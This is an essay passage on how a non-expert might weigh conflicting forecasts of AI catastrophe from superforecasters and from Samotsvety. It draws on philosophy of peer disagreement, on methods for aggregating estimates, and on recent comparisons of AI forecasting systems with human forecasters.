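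Lifland's side can reply that superforecasters often haven't thought about AI risk. A former Metaculus employee asked many superforecasters and professional forecasters about the subject and found that they often knew almost none of the arguments and weren't interested in discussing them. If that is typical, a combined forecast from superforecasters in general would reflect little thought about AI.

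That reply is much weaker against the superforecasters whose estimates people cite, because they had studied AI risk in the XPT, the review of Carlsmith's report or the 2023 debate. A rule that favours both skill and study therefore includes these superforecasters as well as Samotsvety, and the two groups' estimates are still far apart.

### When agreement adds little

Goldman objects to settling a disagreement by counting the experts on each side, because a guru with a thousand obedient followers is no more credible than a guru with none. He uses probability theory to show when a second opinion adds evidence.

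Suppose an expert called X believes a hypothesis H. The evidence from X's belief is the ratio:

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)

If a second expert, Y, believes it too, the novice should multiply that ratio by:

P(Y believes H | X does, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X does, and H is false)

If Y always copies X, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. It also adds none if Y copies X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

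Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they reached their conclusions independently. In an invented example, a danger has a 1% chance of being real, and each expert is twice as likely to warn of it if it is real as if it is not. Ten independent warnings would raise the probability to 91%. If nine of the ten experts were repeating the first, it would rise only to 2%.

Real forecasters fall between these extremes. Samotsvety's members discussed one report together for weeks, so their eleven answers provide less evidence than eleven independent ones would. But Goldman allows that someone who hears another person's reasons and looks for flaws that person missed can still add evidence by agreeing. The members' answers also varied too widely for them all to be copying a leader.

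Low estimates can share sources too. Many superforecasters learned the same methods, know one another and start from the same observation that the world usually changes slowly. If all their errors are equally large and any two have a correlation of r, the average of n forecasts is as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As an illustration, assume that forecasters' errors within each group have a correlation of 0.5. Samotsvety's eleven forecasters would then be worth 1.8 independent ones and the XPT's 89 superforecasters would be worth 2.0, so the larger group's size would give it almost no advantage.

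The two groups also overlap, since several Samotsvety members are certified superforecasters. Giving each group one vote may therefore count some people twice.

### Disagreement between equals

The philosopher Adam Elga (2006) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that when people disagree with someone they regard as equally reliable, they should think the other person just as likely to be right. This is the "equal weight view".

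In his argument, two friends judge the winners of a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. At first, they believe they are equally good judges. If, each time they disagree, one friend is 70% confident of being right, that friend will eventually become almost certain of being the better judge. This would be absurd, because the friend has learned only that they disagree.

People make a similar mistake about AI forecasters when they use their own answer to the disputed question to decide whose answer to trust. A worried reader may decide that superforecasters are bad at forecasting AI because 0.38% looks too low, and a sceptic may dismiss Samotsvety because 25% looks too high. The superforecasters' errors on AI benchmarks are better evidence against them, because a person can recognise those errors without an opinion on extinction.

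The equal weight view doesn't always require a simple average. Elga bases the weight on how likely a person would have thought the other to be right before working through the disputed question. If two friends split a modest restaurant bill and one calculates $28 each while the other calculates $280, the first can reasonably stick with $28, because wildly implausible answers are usually mistakes. That defence is weaker if the second friend finds $28 equally absurd. Sceptics and worried forecasters often react this way to each other's figures.

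Elga also thinks that people with deep political disagreements rarely count as equals on any one issue. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion. Ann also thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and many related questions, so she had reason to expect Beth to be wrong about abortion too. If Ann sets those questions aside, she has no clear basis for judging Beth.

Skilled groups that disagree about AI usually still agree on some of the underlying questions. The superforecasters and Carlsmith, for example, agreed on much of his argument and differed mainly on its later premises. On Elga's account, this agreement gives each side some reason to take the other's final estimate seriously. That reason is weaker for forecasters who also disagree about how fast the world can change, because they agree on less.

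Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, rejects the equal weight view because it ignores which person has assessed the evidence correctly. Under that view, two people with unreasonable beliefs could make them reasonable just by splitting the difference. Kelly argues that people should consider both the original evidence and the fact that others disagree. For AI risk, this means a reader who finds a serious flaw in one side's argument should take it into account, even if the two sides have equally good records, but this doesn't help a novice who can't find one.

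Gregory Lewis, a Samotsvety member who wasn't among the eleven forecasters who produced the 25% estimate, argued for much more deference in his 2017 essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He distinguished the probability a person's own reasoning supports from the one they should hold after considering other informed people's views, and thought the second should usually guide their actions. Samotsvety's published questions don't specify which kind of probability the members gave. If some had already adjusted their answers towards other people's, a reader who averages those answers with the superforecasters' adjusts for the same disagreement twice.

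### Combining two estimates

Combining the groups' estimates avoids choosing one over the other, but it requires a choice of method and weights. In an invented example, two groups answer the same question about AI risk, and one says 1% and the other 25%.

| Weight on the 1% and the 25% | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Three to one | 7% | 2.4% |
| Equal | 13% | 5.5% |
| One to three | 19% | 12% |

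The formula used to combine the groups' forecasts can change the result as much as a judgment about which group is better. With equal weights, switching from the plain average to the geometric mean of odds cuts the result from 13% to 5.5%. Keeping the plain average but giving the low group three times as much weight cuts it only to 7%. To reach 5.5% with a plain average, a reader would have to give the low group more than four times as much weight as the high one.

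As in the earlier case of two experts, the plain average is right for someone who believes one of the groups has the correct probability but doesn't know which.

The geometric mean of odds is better if each group's odds are the true odds multiplied or divided by some random factor, because errors in opposite directions then tend to cancel out.

For AI risk, the plain average seems more suitable, because the groups disagree mostly about what the same public evidence implies. This judgement is uncertain, so anyone who publishes a combined figure should give the results of both methods.

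The choice of method matters less when the estimates are closer together. Superforecasters gave 6% and Samotsvety 38% on the most similar questions the two groups answered, which were about existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. The plain average is 22% and the geometric mean of odds gives about 17%. Both averages are rough because the superforecasters' question was narrower.

### AI forecasting systems

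AI systems are now another skilled group that people could consult. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters' on the institute's forecasting benchmark. The best-scoring system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI system to score better than the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

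The institute had last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, and it used a statistical adjustment to compare them with those of AI systems that had answered different questions. It acknowledged that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. "Indistinguishable" therefore doesn't mean that the institute had shown the two to be equal.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters in the comparison had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally rely on discussion and updating. The company also complained that the institute hadn't established whether the best systems were making their own forecasts or repeating market prices. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. If an AI system copies the market, its agreement with the market adds no evidence, as with Goldman's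 obedient follower.

Several months earlier, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a superforecaster had raised another problem: if the institute keeps testing many AI systems, one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in whether AI systems can match them. Some people who think AI systems are catching up have an interest too. De Neufville, for example, works with Preseen, a company that makes one of these systems. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that AI systems were now close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had argued that they couldn't compete. He noted that in August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, but he compared such results to exhibition matches.

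Newer evidence suggests that any human lead over AI systems is now small. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports that a team of ten Metaculus professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. If the two teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 would arise by chance more than nine times in ten. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual AI system.

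In the same contest, a team of all 274 AI systems scored about 12 points per question worse than the professionals, so combining the ten best systems worked much better than combining them all. This favours selecting forecasters before averaging their forecasts, at least on questions where scores can identify the good ones.

The dispute is about ordinary forecasting questions, and none of these participants cites an AI system's estimate of AI catastrophe. The nearest example is in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, where Scott Alexander asked two systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance, and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. Such a treaty is one way people might avoid a catastrophe, so these low forecasts are, if anything, a reason to be more worried.

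Alexander had a stake in the treaty, because many people who share his concerns about AI were putting money and effort into it. He decided not to defer to the AI forecasting systems, since the question was too different from the ones they had forecast well. He admitted this was awkward in an essay about other people's reluctance to trust such systems. His reason would apply at least as strongly to a question about extinction.

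AI systems also seem to share the superforecasters' tendency to underestimate AI progress. Alexander counts them among the forecasters who have done so repeatedly, including on the Millennium Problem question. And a system that searches the web for estimates of AI risk may find the XPT's and Samotsvety's figures, so its answer could partly be an average of existing forecasts.

These systems could still help by answering questions that nobody has asked both human groups. FutureSearch's system produced one forecast for Alexander in five minutes for $8. At that price, a researcher could ask it about takeover, catastrophe and extinction by the same date, then change the wording and check whether its answers stay consistent. Questions that assume AGI has arrived would be harder. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute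 tested them in about late 2025.
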